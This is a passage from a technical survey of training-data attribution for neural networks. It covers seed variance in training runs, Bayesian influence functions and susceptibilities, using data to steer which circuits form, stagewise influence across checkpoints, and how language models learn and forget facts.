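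All 80 models started from the same pretrained network, apart from the replaced layers, so they probably differed less than 80 fully independent models would. Zhao and colleagues avoided this limitation in a smaller test by training transformers from scratch to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" The examples were consistent with two rules, the correct grammatical one and a superficial one based on word order. Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. When 10% of these sentences favoured the grammatical rule, some of the 80 runs scored 0% on new sentences that told the rules apart, and others scored 80% to 100%. Even when all of these sentences favoured the grammatical rule, some runs learned the wrong one.

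Averages can hide this pattern. When 90% of the sentences favoured the grammatical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, so most runs applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and a few scored 0%. More data of the right kind might improve every three-layer run, but among six-layer models it could only improve the few runs that fail.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, investigated what distinguishes training runs that succeed from those that fail. A transformer's *attention heads* determine which earlier words the model uses to predict the next one. The team examined the Pythia language models, whose developers released ten versions of each size with different seeds, and checkpoints from throughout training. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated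 sequence, but all ten versions succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. In the models that succeeded, the ability appeared abruptly and at very different points in training.

The jump coincided with a change in certain attention heads, which until then had spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous word and another to the word the model had to copy. To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before it and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint, leaving everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement. They had chosen the heads for their effect on the same prompt, which made a positive result more likely, but the test still shows that the earlier model could do most of the task once it attended to the right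 words.

The data affected how hard the patterns were to find. In an artificial task where each symbol depended on three neighbouring symbols in the previous row, models learned easily when rows were short. With rows of 512 symbols, no model made progress in 10,000 steps, although the rule was the same. When models were also pushed towards the correct attention pattern, they learned the task almost immediately.

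These experiments suggest how data could change the odds of success without changing what a successful model looks like. They don't identify which documents change the odds, because the ten Pythia versions of each size were not trained on deliberately different datasets. The language models also had fewer than a billion parameters, and their tasks were simple.

### How many runs a comparison needs

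Suppose a training run learns a capability with probability 0.5 on the full dataset and 0.3 without a certain source. An experimenter who trains one model with the source and one without it will see no difference half the time. In 35% of cases, the source will seem essential, because only the model trained with it succeeds. In the remaining 15%, it will seem harmful.

The number of runs needed on each dataset for a reliable comparison is approximately

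$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two probabilities of success. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% *power*. For 0.5 and 0.3, this gives $7.84\times0.46/0.04$, or about 90 runs with the source and another 90 without it.

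| Success probability without the source (0.5 with it) | Runs needed on each dataset |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 384 |

With ten runs on each dataset, as many as there are Pythia versions of each size, the chance of detecting a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 is only about 15%. With 80 runs per mixture, as in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, it is still only about 75%. Detecting a doubling of the variance with the same reliability also takes many runs, about 65 on each dataset if results follow a bell curve.

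Each comparison can use the same 90 baseline runs, so testing 100 sources separately would take about 9,000 more runs. But at a 5% significance threshold, about five of 100 irrelevant sources would appear to matter by chance, and a stricter threshold would require more runs per source.

Using the same seeds on both datasets can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose removing the source turns 20% of runs from successes into failures and never turns a failure into a success. About 40 matched pairs, or 80 runs, would then be enough, instead of 180 unmatched runs. This reduction disappears if removing the source changes training so much that a seed's result on one dataset doesn't help predict its result on the other.

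### One particular model or the average run

Matching seeds raises the question of which effect we want to know, the effect on one specific model, which *MAGIC* estimates, or the average effect on newly trained ones. Let $f$ be the result of a random run on some dataset and $\hat f$ a prediction made from the data alone. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2+\text{Var}(f)$$

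A better attribution method can reduce the first part but not the second, which comes from the seed. If half the runs score 0 and half score 1, the best prediction is 0.5, and its expected squared error is 0.25. Fixing the starting weights and the batches removes the second part, because the same data then always produce the same model.

The case for studying one model is strongest when that model has already done something harmful, such as giving dangerous advice after deployment. Investigators then want to know whether certain documents caused that model to give the advice, and an average over models that nobody trained could mislead them. In the example with two minima, a run that started at 0.2 ends at 1 only because of the removed example, while a run that started at 0.8 would have ended there anyway. The average effect is the same whichever of these runs produced the deployed model.

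The last row of the earlier table shows a more extreme case. Removing the data reverses the result of every run, so the data were decisive for each model. But the distribution of results is the same with and without the data, so every version of distributional influence is zero. Someone choosing data for a new run could therefore ignore the source, but someone investigating an existing model would need to consider it.

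For decisions about future training, the average across runs is a better target for attribution than any single run. The spread also matters if rare failures would be serious. A developer can't know in advance which seed will turn out well, and a result that depends on one seed may vanish after a trivial change to the training code. General claims about data, such as that a certain kind of text makes models less honest, also need evidence from several seeds.

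According to *MAGIC*, if a method were perfect for specific models, averaging its predictions over many seeds would give a perfect method for the average run. Keeping the predictions separate would give the whole distribution of outcomes. An accurate average isn't enough to work out what any one run would have done.

For one measurement, applying MAGIC to 90 seeds would take as much computation as 270 to 450 training runs. With more than about four groups to compare, that is still less than retraining 90 times for each group, because the same scores can be used for every group. But a derivative can miss data removals that send a run to a different minimum. These may matter most for a capability that only some runs learn, and checking them still requires retraining.

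## How model components respond to shifts in the training distribution

Comparing many training runs shows how data affect a model's behaviour, but it takes a lot of computation and doesn't show which parts of the model are involved. Bayesian methods instead sample many parameter settings near a single trained model. Covariances across these samples can link training data to the model's outputs or to one of its internal components.

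### A posterior around one checkpoint

A Bayesian posterior gives each parameter setting a probability that falls exponentially with its total loss on the data. Exploring every possible setting of a neural network is infeasible, so researchers add a penalty for moving away from a checkpoint $\hat\theta$:

$$p(\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\Big)$$

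A larger $\gamma$ keeps the settings closer to the checkpoint. The justification for keeping them close comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings produce the same outputs. In this theory, the posterior concentrates in separate regions, and learning moves probability from one region to another as data accumulate. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as one such region and calls it the checkpoint's local Bayesian model. This makes a posterior average well defined at any point in training, but it doesn't establish that the average predicts what retraining would do.

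### Influence as a covariance

Suppose we give a training example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The posterior average of the measurement $m$ becomes

$$\mathbb E_\epsilon[m]=\frac{\int m(\theta)\,e^{-\epsilon\ell_z(\theta)}\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int e^{-\epsilon\ell_z(\theta)}\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}$$

At $\epsilon=0$, differentiating the numerator contributes $-\mathbb E[m\,\ell_z]$ and differentiating the denominator contributes $+\mathbb E[m]\,\mathbb E[\ell_z]$. Together they give the *Bayesian influence function*:

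$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathbb E_\epsilon[m]\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-\text{Cov}(\ell_z,\,m)$$

Without the penalty, the earlier model that predicts the mean of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 has a bell-curve posterior centred on 5 with a variance of 1/5. Near 5, the loss on the example 11 falls at a rate of 6 per unit increase in the parameter, so its covariance with the parameter is $-6\times0.2=-1.2$. The influence is the negative of this covariance, $+1.2$. Deleting the example corresponds to $\epsilon=-1$, so the predicted change is −1.2, the same as the classical influence function gave. Adding a penalty with $\gamma=5$ halves the variance and therefore the estimate. Damping the Hessian has the same effect.

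The two formulas agree more generally when the loss curves upward in every direction and the dataset is large. The posterior is then close to a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse Hessian, and the classical formula is the leading term of the Bayesian one. The remaining terms involve the curvature of the example's loss and of the measurement, and they shrink as the dataset grows. With the penalty, the leading term is the damped formula. A neural network's plain Hessian may have no inverse, but the covariance still exists.

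### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

The noisy training steps that produce the samples usually follow a rule called *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)+\gamma(\theta_t-\hat\theta)\Big)+\text{noise of variance }\eta$$

The *inverse temperature* $\beta$ controls how strongly the data constrain the parameters. The samples replace the inverse Hessian because their spread matches what it would predict. The noise carries the parameters further in flat directions than in steep ones, where the gradient soon pushes them back.

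*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* compares its method with EK-FAC, the approximation to the inverse Hessian that Grosse and colleagues used on large language models. On CIFAR-10, the two methods predicted the results of retraining about equally well. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method had a linear datamodeling score of 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a plain comparison of gradients.

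The method's main advantage is that one set of samples gives the influence of every training token on every test token. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". For a few hundred text sequences, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models tested. But that comparison measured only speed, because retraining models of that size to check accuracy was too expensive. Each sample requires computing the loss again on every example under study, so the method is poorly suited to searching an entire pretraining corpus.

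### Susceptibility

The measurement can describe a single component, such as an attention head, instead of the loss on a test question. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep all the other parameters at their trained values, let only the component's parameters vary, and measure how far the average loss rises above its value at the checkpoint. We write this rise as $\phi_C$.

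Now suppose a small share $h$ of the training distribution $q$ is replaced by another distribution $q'$, such as computer code, so that the mixture is $(1-h)q+hq'$. The component's *susceptibility* is the rate at which the posterior average of $\phi_C$ changes as $h$ increases from zero, up to a scale factor. The derivation is the same as before and gives

$$\chi=-\text{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\;L'-L\big)$$

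where $L$ and $L'$ are the average losses on the two distributions. The new distribution can also consist of a single token $y$ following a context $x$. Replacing $L'$ with the loss on that token gives a *per-token susceptibility*, and averaging these values over the text in $q'$ recovers the susceptibility to the whole shift.

Baker and colleagues interpret the sign of a susceptibility after subtracting the head's average. A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely. However, the values barely correlated with how much the loss on each token changed when Baker and colleagues disabled a head. They take this to mean that susceptibilities contain information that disabling heads doesn't reveal. It also means that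 the sign is a poor guide to how the loss on a token would change without the head.

### The response matrix

The susceptibilities form a *response matrix* with one row per token and one column per head. Principal component analysis breaks this matrix into a few main patterns, each pairing a set of tokens with a set of heads that respond to them similarly.

Baker and colleagues tried this on a transformer with three million parameters, two layers and eight attention heads per layer. Earlier work had found that this model contains an *induction circuit*, which continues repeated sequences. If "Prior Art" has already appeared in the text, the circuit helps predict "Art" the next time "Prior" appears. As in the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, some heads attend to the previous token and others, called induction heads, attend to the token to copy.

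The first component mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, and all the heads responded in much the same way. The second component contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. It was positive for all five heads in the induction circuit and negative for the other eleven, although the analysis did not use circuit membership. The same division appeared in models trained with four different seeds. This component accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but chance would be unlikely to produce the same division four times. A third component was related to closing brackets, though less clearly.

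The test is convincing because the right answer was already known, but it doesn't show that the method can find unknown circuits. Showing that would require confirming a new finding by other means.

### Clusters of tokens with similar responses

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They computed the responses of its attention heads to 780,000 tokens in context, linked each token to those with the most similar responses, and searched for clusters of tokens with many internal links and few external ones. They found 510 clusters.

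Many clusters reflected a token's function and not just its spelling. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those used to format text, and opening quotation marks were separate from closing ones. Conversely, one cluster contained the letters h, u, y, o and w when they appeared as variables after a multiplication sign. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described over 90% of the tokens.

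Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by writing the relationship between contexts and next tokens as a sum of simple patterns, or *modes*. One mode might distinguish sentences followed by a capitalised word from those followed by a new line. A token's response is then a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes, less a constant:

$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi$$

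The weights $s_{\alpha\beta}$ depend only on the data, and $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to a pair of modes. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights and therefore similar responses. This may explain the clusters, but the modes of real text are unknown, and the experiment did not test the explanation directly.

Of the clusters, 50.8% matched features that another interpretability method, the *sparse autoencoder*, had found in a model with 70 million parameters. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. This suggests that much of the structure is not specific to susceptibilities.

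### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities predict how components respond to a change in the data, one can work backwards from a desired response to the change that would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the predicted response as $d\mu=\chi\,dh$, where $dh$ lists small changes in the weights of different data and $d\mu$ lists the resulting changes in the components. The smallest change in the data that comes closest to a target is

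$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of the response matrix.

For example, suppose each extra unit of code raises the value for head A by 2 and the value for head B by 1, and each extra unit of prose raises both values by 1. Adding one unit of code and removing one unit of prose then raises head A's value by 1 and leaves head B's unchanged.

Wang and Murfet first used this method to strengthen or weaken the induction circuit in the three-million-parameter transformer. The calculation selected the tokens most strongly associated with the second component. They then trained new models with the loss on these tokens multiplied by zero, one, two or four, using four models for each weight. A weight of zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of two and four made the heads appear earlier and work more strongly. Models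 with a weight of four often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

The result confirms the prediction, but the prediction was fairly easy, since a model that never learns from repeated sequences is unlikely to form a circuit for continuing them. None of the four settings selected tokens by simply searching for repeated word pairs, which might have worked as well.

In the second experiment, a harder test, models learned to classify sequences of parentheses as correctly or incorrectly formed, but the training data fitted two rules equally well. One rule requires proper nesting, as in "(())". The other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so it also accepts "))((". Wang and Murfet identified the rule each model had learned by testing it on sequences like "))((", which the training data left out.

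To choose between the rules, they used the *local learning coefficient* $\lambda$, which measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters around a solution. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. If two solutions fit $n$ examples equally well, the posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient by roughly $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ to 1, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between the coefficients. With 1,000 examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. Raising the coefficient of the unwanted solution should therefore make training less likely to produce it.

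The susceptibilities identified two useful kinds of example. "Almost nested" sequences, which are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, were predicted to raise the coefficient for the nesting rule. "Almost equal" sequences, which have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, were predicted to raise the coefficient for the counting rule. Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on each version of the data.

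| Training data | Measured change in the coefficient | Average accuracy on the left-out sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested sequences | Rose for nesting, barely changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal sequences | Fell for both, mostly for nesting | 0.497 |

High accuracy means the models had learned to nest. Both changes shifted the outcome in the intended direction, and the first eliminated the nesting rule. But the almost-equal sequences, which were supposed to make the counting rule harder, made nesting easier instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change, which replaced about a third of the original 200,000 examples, was too large for a linear prediction.

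Hitchcock and colleagues also used susceptibilities to predict which data would help a model learn. Their 15-million-parameter transformer learned to generate grids in which filled cells form a connected path from bottom to top. Based on susceptibilities for the cells that had to be filled to complete a path, they predicted that the model would learn this skill faster from sparser grids. Retraining confirmed the prediction, though one might have guessed it without susceptibilities, because a sparse grid offers fewer alternative paths.

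### Tracing a component with influence functions

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) links data to components without using the posterior. It uses ordinary influence functions but restricts the gradients and the Hessian to one component's parameters. It measures each training sample's influence on a score for the component's function, such as how strongly a head attends to earlier matches, and ranks the samples by how much they promote that function.

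Chen and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters around the time induction heads and previous-token heads form. They either ignored or repeated the highest-ranked samples, which made up no more than 10% of the data. Ignoring them delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and strings of the same few characters.

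Still, models with and without these samples eventually reached similar head scores. Induction heads began to form even when training ignored a random 95% of the samples. The influential samples therefore mainly changed how quickly the heads formed. In Wang and Murfet's experiment, by contrast, a weight of zero almost entirely prevented the heads from forming, probably because their method suppressed the relevant tokens throughout the training data, while Chen and colleagues left many other repetitive texts in place.

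The same interventions also changed the models' *in-context learning*, the ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions. Chen and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but the evidence is weaker than that because repetitive text could improve both separately. Isolating the role of the heads requires intervening on the heads themselves rather than on the data.

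### Does the posterior describe trained models?

Gradient descent produces one model, not a sample from a posterior. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between gradient descent and the posterior is a hypothesis, supported by some theory and experiments. There are clear reasons to doubt it, since the order of the training examples can change the outcome of training but doesn't affect the posterior. A posterior around one checkpoint also gives little information about distant solutions that another seed might reach.

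The parentheses experiment is the best evidence in favour, because Wang and Murfet used it to predict how the outcomes of 100 new runs would shift. They avoided the problem of distant solutions by measuring susceptibilities around models that had already learned each rule. They couldn't have done this for a capability that no existing model had learned. The learning coefficients also changed unexpectedly, so success in steering the models doesn't fully confirm the theory behind it.

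### How far the samples should spread

The results also depend on the sampler's step size, temperature and penalty, and there is no established way to choose them. The Bayesian influence scores were stable across a wide range of settings on CIFAR-10 but not on the fine-tuned language model, where the score of 0.110 was the best from an extensive search.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a more basic problem in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, so the sampled models made different predictions from the model under study. When a penalty was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected almost nothing but the penalty.

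Ji and colleagues instead drew small random changes directly and kept only those that preserved the predictions. Within this range, the loss's ordinary curvature almost entirely determined the learning coefficient they estimated, and higher-order effects typically contributed about 0.03%. Supporters of the Bayesian approach often cite its sensitivity to such effects as an advantage over influence functions, but here the advantage was negligible. Ji and colleagues did not test susceptibilities, and smaller models may be easier to sample, but the published susceptibility estimates rely on the same kind of sampler.

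They also checked whether the estimates identified the components that mattered. On artificial bracket sequences, ranking the model's 144 components by estimated learning coefficient gave a correlation of 0.64 with ranking them by the effect of disabling each one. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16.

### Evidence from larger models

The experiments that retrained models on altered data used small models. Chen and colleagues used the largest, with 160 million parameters, while the patterning experiments on language used only three million. Chen and colleagues also ranked training samples for models with one and seven billion parameters, but they only inspected the top samples and did not retrain those models.

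Measuring susceptibilities in larger models is affordable, but interpreting the results may be harder. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 on one checkpoint of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Gordon and colleagues found that the clusters from Pythia-14M stayed much more coherent than random groups in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358 in each, although larger models presumably learn more patterns. They suggest that sampling is harder with more parameters, or that the responses to many patterns blur together.

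Patterning takes far more computation because it needs susceptibilities for much of the training data. For the induction experiment, measuring them took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models get larger, because the computation needed to train a model well grows roughly with the square of its size, while the computation needed to measure a fixed number of components grows only linearly. They also propose training a second model to predict susceptibilities, so that only a fraction of the tokens would need direct measurement.

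## When in training an example matters

A Bayesian influence function needs only one checkpoint, so a researcher with checkpoints from a whole training run can recompute it at each one to find out when an example affected the model and how strongly. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) calls this *stagewise attribution*. TracIn and SOURCE also use several checkpoints, but they add an example's effects together. If an example helps by three units early in training and harms by three units later, its total score is zero and neither effect is visible.

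### Influence within and between phases

Lee and colleagues call the regions of parameter settings that singular learning theory describes *phases*. Suppose the posterior gives probability $\pi$ to the old phase and $1-\pi$ to the new one during a transition. Let $d_i$ be the average loss on example $i$ in the old phase minus its average loss in the new one.

In the old phase, the loss on $i$ is on average $(1-\pi)d_i$ above its overall mean. In the new phase, it is $\pi d_i$ below. The same is true of another example $j$. Multiplying the deviations of $i$ and $j$ and averaging over the phases gives

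$$\pi(1-\pi)^2d_id_j+(1-\pi)\pi^2d_id_j=\pi(1-\pi)\,d_id_j$$

This is the between-phase part of the covariance. The rest comes from variation inside each phase, so the total is

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=\pi C_{\text{old}}+(1-\pi)C_{\text{new}}+\pi(1-\pi)\,d_id_j$$

where $C_{\text{old}}$ and $C_{\text{new}}$ are the covariances within the phases. The influence of $i$ on the loss on $j$ is the negative of this total, so a negative influence means that $i$ helps.

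Suppose the new phase lowers the loss on $i$ by 2 and the loss on $j$ by 1. The between-phase part is $0.5\times0.5\times2\times1=0.5$ when the phases are equally likely, and $0.9\times0.1\times2\times1=0.18$ when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The theory therefore predicts that influence can peak in the middle of a transition, and that the peaks are highest for the examples whose losses change most.

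The peak can also reverse the sign of the influence. The table is based on an assumed covariance of −0.3 within each phase, so giving $i$ more weight makes the model worse on $j$ outside the transition.

| Probability of the old phase | Between-phase part | Total covariance | Influence of $i$ on $j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −0.30 | +0.30 (harms) |
| 90% | 0.18 | −0.12 | +0.12 (harms) |
| 50% | 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.20 (helps) |
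| 10% | 0.18 | −0.12 | +0.12 (harms) |
| 0% | 0 | −0.30 | +0.30 (harms) |

If $C_{\text{old}}$ and $C_{\text{new}}$ have opposite signs, the change of sign is permanent.

In theory, these transitions are brief. Suppose the new phase has an average loss lower by $\Delta L$ but a local learning coefficient higher by $\Delta\lambda$. After $n$ examples, the odds in favour of the new phase are roughly $e^{n\Delta L}/n^{\Delta\lambda}$ to 1. With a loss difference of 0.01 and a coefficient difference of 5, the old phase has a probability of about 90% at 3,900 examples, 50% at 4,170 and 10% at 4,400. A researcher with widely spaced checkpoints could easily miss the peak.

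The derivation describes a posterior that covers both phases, but the sampler stays close to one checkpoint and may never reach the other phase. A measured peak is therefore consistent with the theory but could have another cause.

### A network that learns about animals and plants

In their clearest test, Lee and colleagues train a small linear network to learn which of 15 features belong to each of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

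While the network is learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example helps it learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. When it starts to separate mammals from birds, the dog example makes its predictions for the sparrow worse. The dog example's influence on the cat changes from helpful to harmful later, when the network has to tell those two apart. In each case the harmful influence is strongest while the network is learning the relevant distinction.

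Lee and colleagues checked this by retraining the network without the dog and comparing the losses throughout training. The results followed a similar pattern to the Bayesian estimates and to a formula the team derived for this network. The agreement with the Bayesian estimates is weaker evidence than the agreement with the formula, because the team chose the sampler settings that best matched the retraining results, while the formula involved no such choice.

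They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs (passes through the data) at a time, starting at different points in training. Removing it around epoch 3,000 hurt learning about the cat the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. These times matched the extremes of the measured influence. For the sparrow, the most sensitive period came earlier. The test measured the change in loss only during the 100 epochs without the dog, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

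The dog's influence probably didn't last in this network. Each object has its own separate input, so with enough training the network can learn all the features of the sparrow or the cat without seeing the dog. Removing the dog only delays this learning, but a delay is enough to produce a peak in influence. Suppose a loss falls steadily from 1 to 0 between steps 5,000 and 6,000, and removing an example delays the fall by 100 steps. The removal then raises the loss by 0.1 during most of the fall and has no effect after step 6,100. An example can therefore have a high peak of influence and make no difference to the finished model.

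### Induction and brackets in Pythia

Lee and colleagues measured influence between tokens at successive checkpoints of Pythia-14M. They sorted tokens into classes by their role in the text, such as opening brackets, closing brackets and tokens that complete a repeated pair, and averaged the influence between each pair of classes. Early in training, the model has not yet seen many of these tokens, so influence at that stage measures how strongly the model would respond to first seeing them.

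Tokens that complete repeated pairs began to help one another after about 128 steps. This influence grew until roughly step 30,000 and then weakened, which fits earlier findings about when Pythia models develop induction circuits. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early on, but soon began to interfere as the model learned to distinguish them. A finer analysis showed that this average for brackets hid opposite effects. Opening and closing brackets of the same type came to help each other later in training if they were curly, square or angle brackets, but not if they were parentheses.

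Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to show in detail how induction heads form, so the team trained another 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, while influence between the unrepeated parts stayed low. The attention heads had started to show induction just before this rise, so in this run the influence scores confirmed the transition but did not predict it.

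To test whether timing matters causally, Lee and colleagues trained a three-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window. Without this extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Adding it in the first 1,500 steps delayed or disrupted their formation, while adding it from step 2,000 to 2,500 barely changed the timing. Later windows sped up learning, and the heads formed as early as step 5,000. At this later stage of the unmodified run, training on some induction tokens increasingly helped the model predict others.

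All the runs started from the same parameters and used the same data order, so the extra weight caused the differences between them. But because they shared one starting point, the experiment can't measure how much the best window varies between seeds. Early emphasis is also not always harmful, since induction heads appeared earlier when Wang and Murfet gave a similar set of tokens four times the usual weight throughout training. It may do damage only if it then stops. Finding the right window also required a complete run without the intervention, which would be a serious obstacle for a large model.

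### Which data move a model towards its final parameters

Stagewise influence still depends on choosing something to measure, such as the loss on induction tokens. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid this choice by asking how far each update moved the model towards its final parameters. If an update changes the parameters by $\Delta_t$, its contribution is the fall in squared distance:

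$$\lVert\theta_T-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_T-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2=2\Delta_t^\top(\theta_T-\theta_t)-\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2$$

For example, suppose a model's only parameter is now 4 and will end at 10. An update that raises it to 5 contributes $36-25=11$, and one that lowers it to 3 contributes $36-49=-13$. The method divides each update's contribution among the examples in the batch. An example with a negative share is called *opposing* because it pushed the parameters away from their final values.

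Nishida and colleagues applied this to 18 Pythia training runs, each with 154 checkpoints, for models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Opposing examples made up 0–1% of the data for most of the first 70,000 steps, about 6% around step 90,000, and 8–10% near the end.

The kind of text that contributed most also changed. During the first half of training, text about computers and science was common among the 5% of examples with the lowest contributions. Later it became less common in the bottom 5% and more common in the top 5%, while books and literature became more common in the bottom 5%. Nishida and colleagues see this as support for the common practice of adding more mathematics and code late in pretraining.

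The evidence for that practice is weak, because the researchers didn't train any models on a different schedule. The pattern also varies with model size. In the models with 70 and 160 million parameters, which account for 11 of the 18 runs, technical text became *more* common among the lowest contributions as training went on. Among the highest contributions, no trend held across all six sizes. When the researchers instead scored each example by how much it lowered the loss on text about a particular subject, as TracIn does, the shift from literature to technical text did not consistently appear.

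The ranking of examples also depends on the choice of endpoint. Using step 140,000 instead of the final step barely changed the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.997, but using step 120,000 reduced the correlation to 0.566, and using step 30,000 made it −0.554. The negative correlation is partly an artefact, because most of the examples compared came from after step 30,000, when moving towards that endpoint meant going backwards. Even so, a contribution measures movement towards one particular set of parameters, so an opposing example may still have improved the model's behaviour.

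Claims about early training need the most caution. The exact calculation requires the parameters at every step, so Nishida and colleagues approximated it by treating all the examples between two checkpoints as if the model had seen them at the earlier one. They compared this approximation with exact values in the 70-million-parameter model.

| Interval | Correlation with exact contributions | Share of variation explained |
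|---|---|---|
| Steps 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.62 | 39% |
| Steps 10,000 to 11,000 | 0.81 | 65% |
| Steps 100,000 to 101,000 | 0.95 | 90% |

The parameters change quickly at first, so a checkpoint soon becomes a poor substitute for the model that saw an example. The evidence for a shift from literature to technical text therefore comes from comparing noisy early scores with much more accurate late ones. Random errors would tend to blur an early pattern, but errors that differ between subjects could create one. The comparison also left out the first 1,000 steps and all the larger models. Even the exact values are calculated as if training used plain gradient descent, although the Pythia models were trained with an adaptive optimizer.

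### How models learn and forget single facts

Researchers were tracking individual examples through training long before stagewise attribution. One method counts *forgetting events*, the times a classifier goes from labelling a training example correctly to labelling it wrongly. An example labelled wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong has two forgetting events. Another method, *dataset cartography*, records the probability the model gives to the correct label after each pass through the data, then plots each example's average probability against its spread. A low average can indicate a wrong label, and a large spread can indicate an ambiguous example. Both methods take little compute because they need only one training run. They describe how the model learned an example but don't measure how that example affected anything else.

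In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns from a single exposure to a fact. They resumed pretraining OLMo, an open language model, from saved checkpoints and added passages of invented facts about things like a fictional government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each exposure raised the probability of the right answer, which then fell until the next exposure. The model learned a fact when these small gains accumulated faster than it forgot them.

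Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. Each time the number of steps since the last exposure doubled, the model lost about the same fraction of its original gain. It forgot more slowly when the repeated passages were paraphrases instead of exact copies. Chang and colleagues infer that a model will never learn a fact that appears too rarely, however long training continues, because it loses each gain before the next exposure. This could explain why language models learn so little about obscure subjects, but the inference relies on extrapolating the forgetting curve.

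The stage of training made little difference to how much a model learned from each exposure to an example. The model gained no more from an exposure after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion, although a model with seven billion parameters gained more than one with a billion. The model seemed to forget repeated copies more slowly at the last checkpoint, but only because the step size had shrunk. The difference disappeared when every checkpoint used the same step size.

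The stage of training mattered much more in another study. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer from scratch on invented biographies. The model quickly learned general patterns, such as how common each birthplace was. It then made almost no progress for a long period before it began learning facts about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

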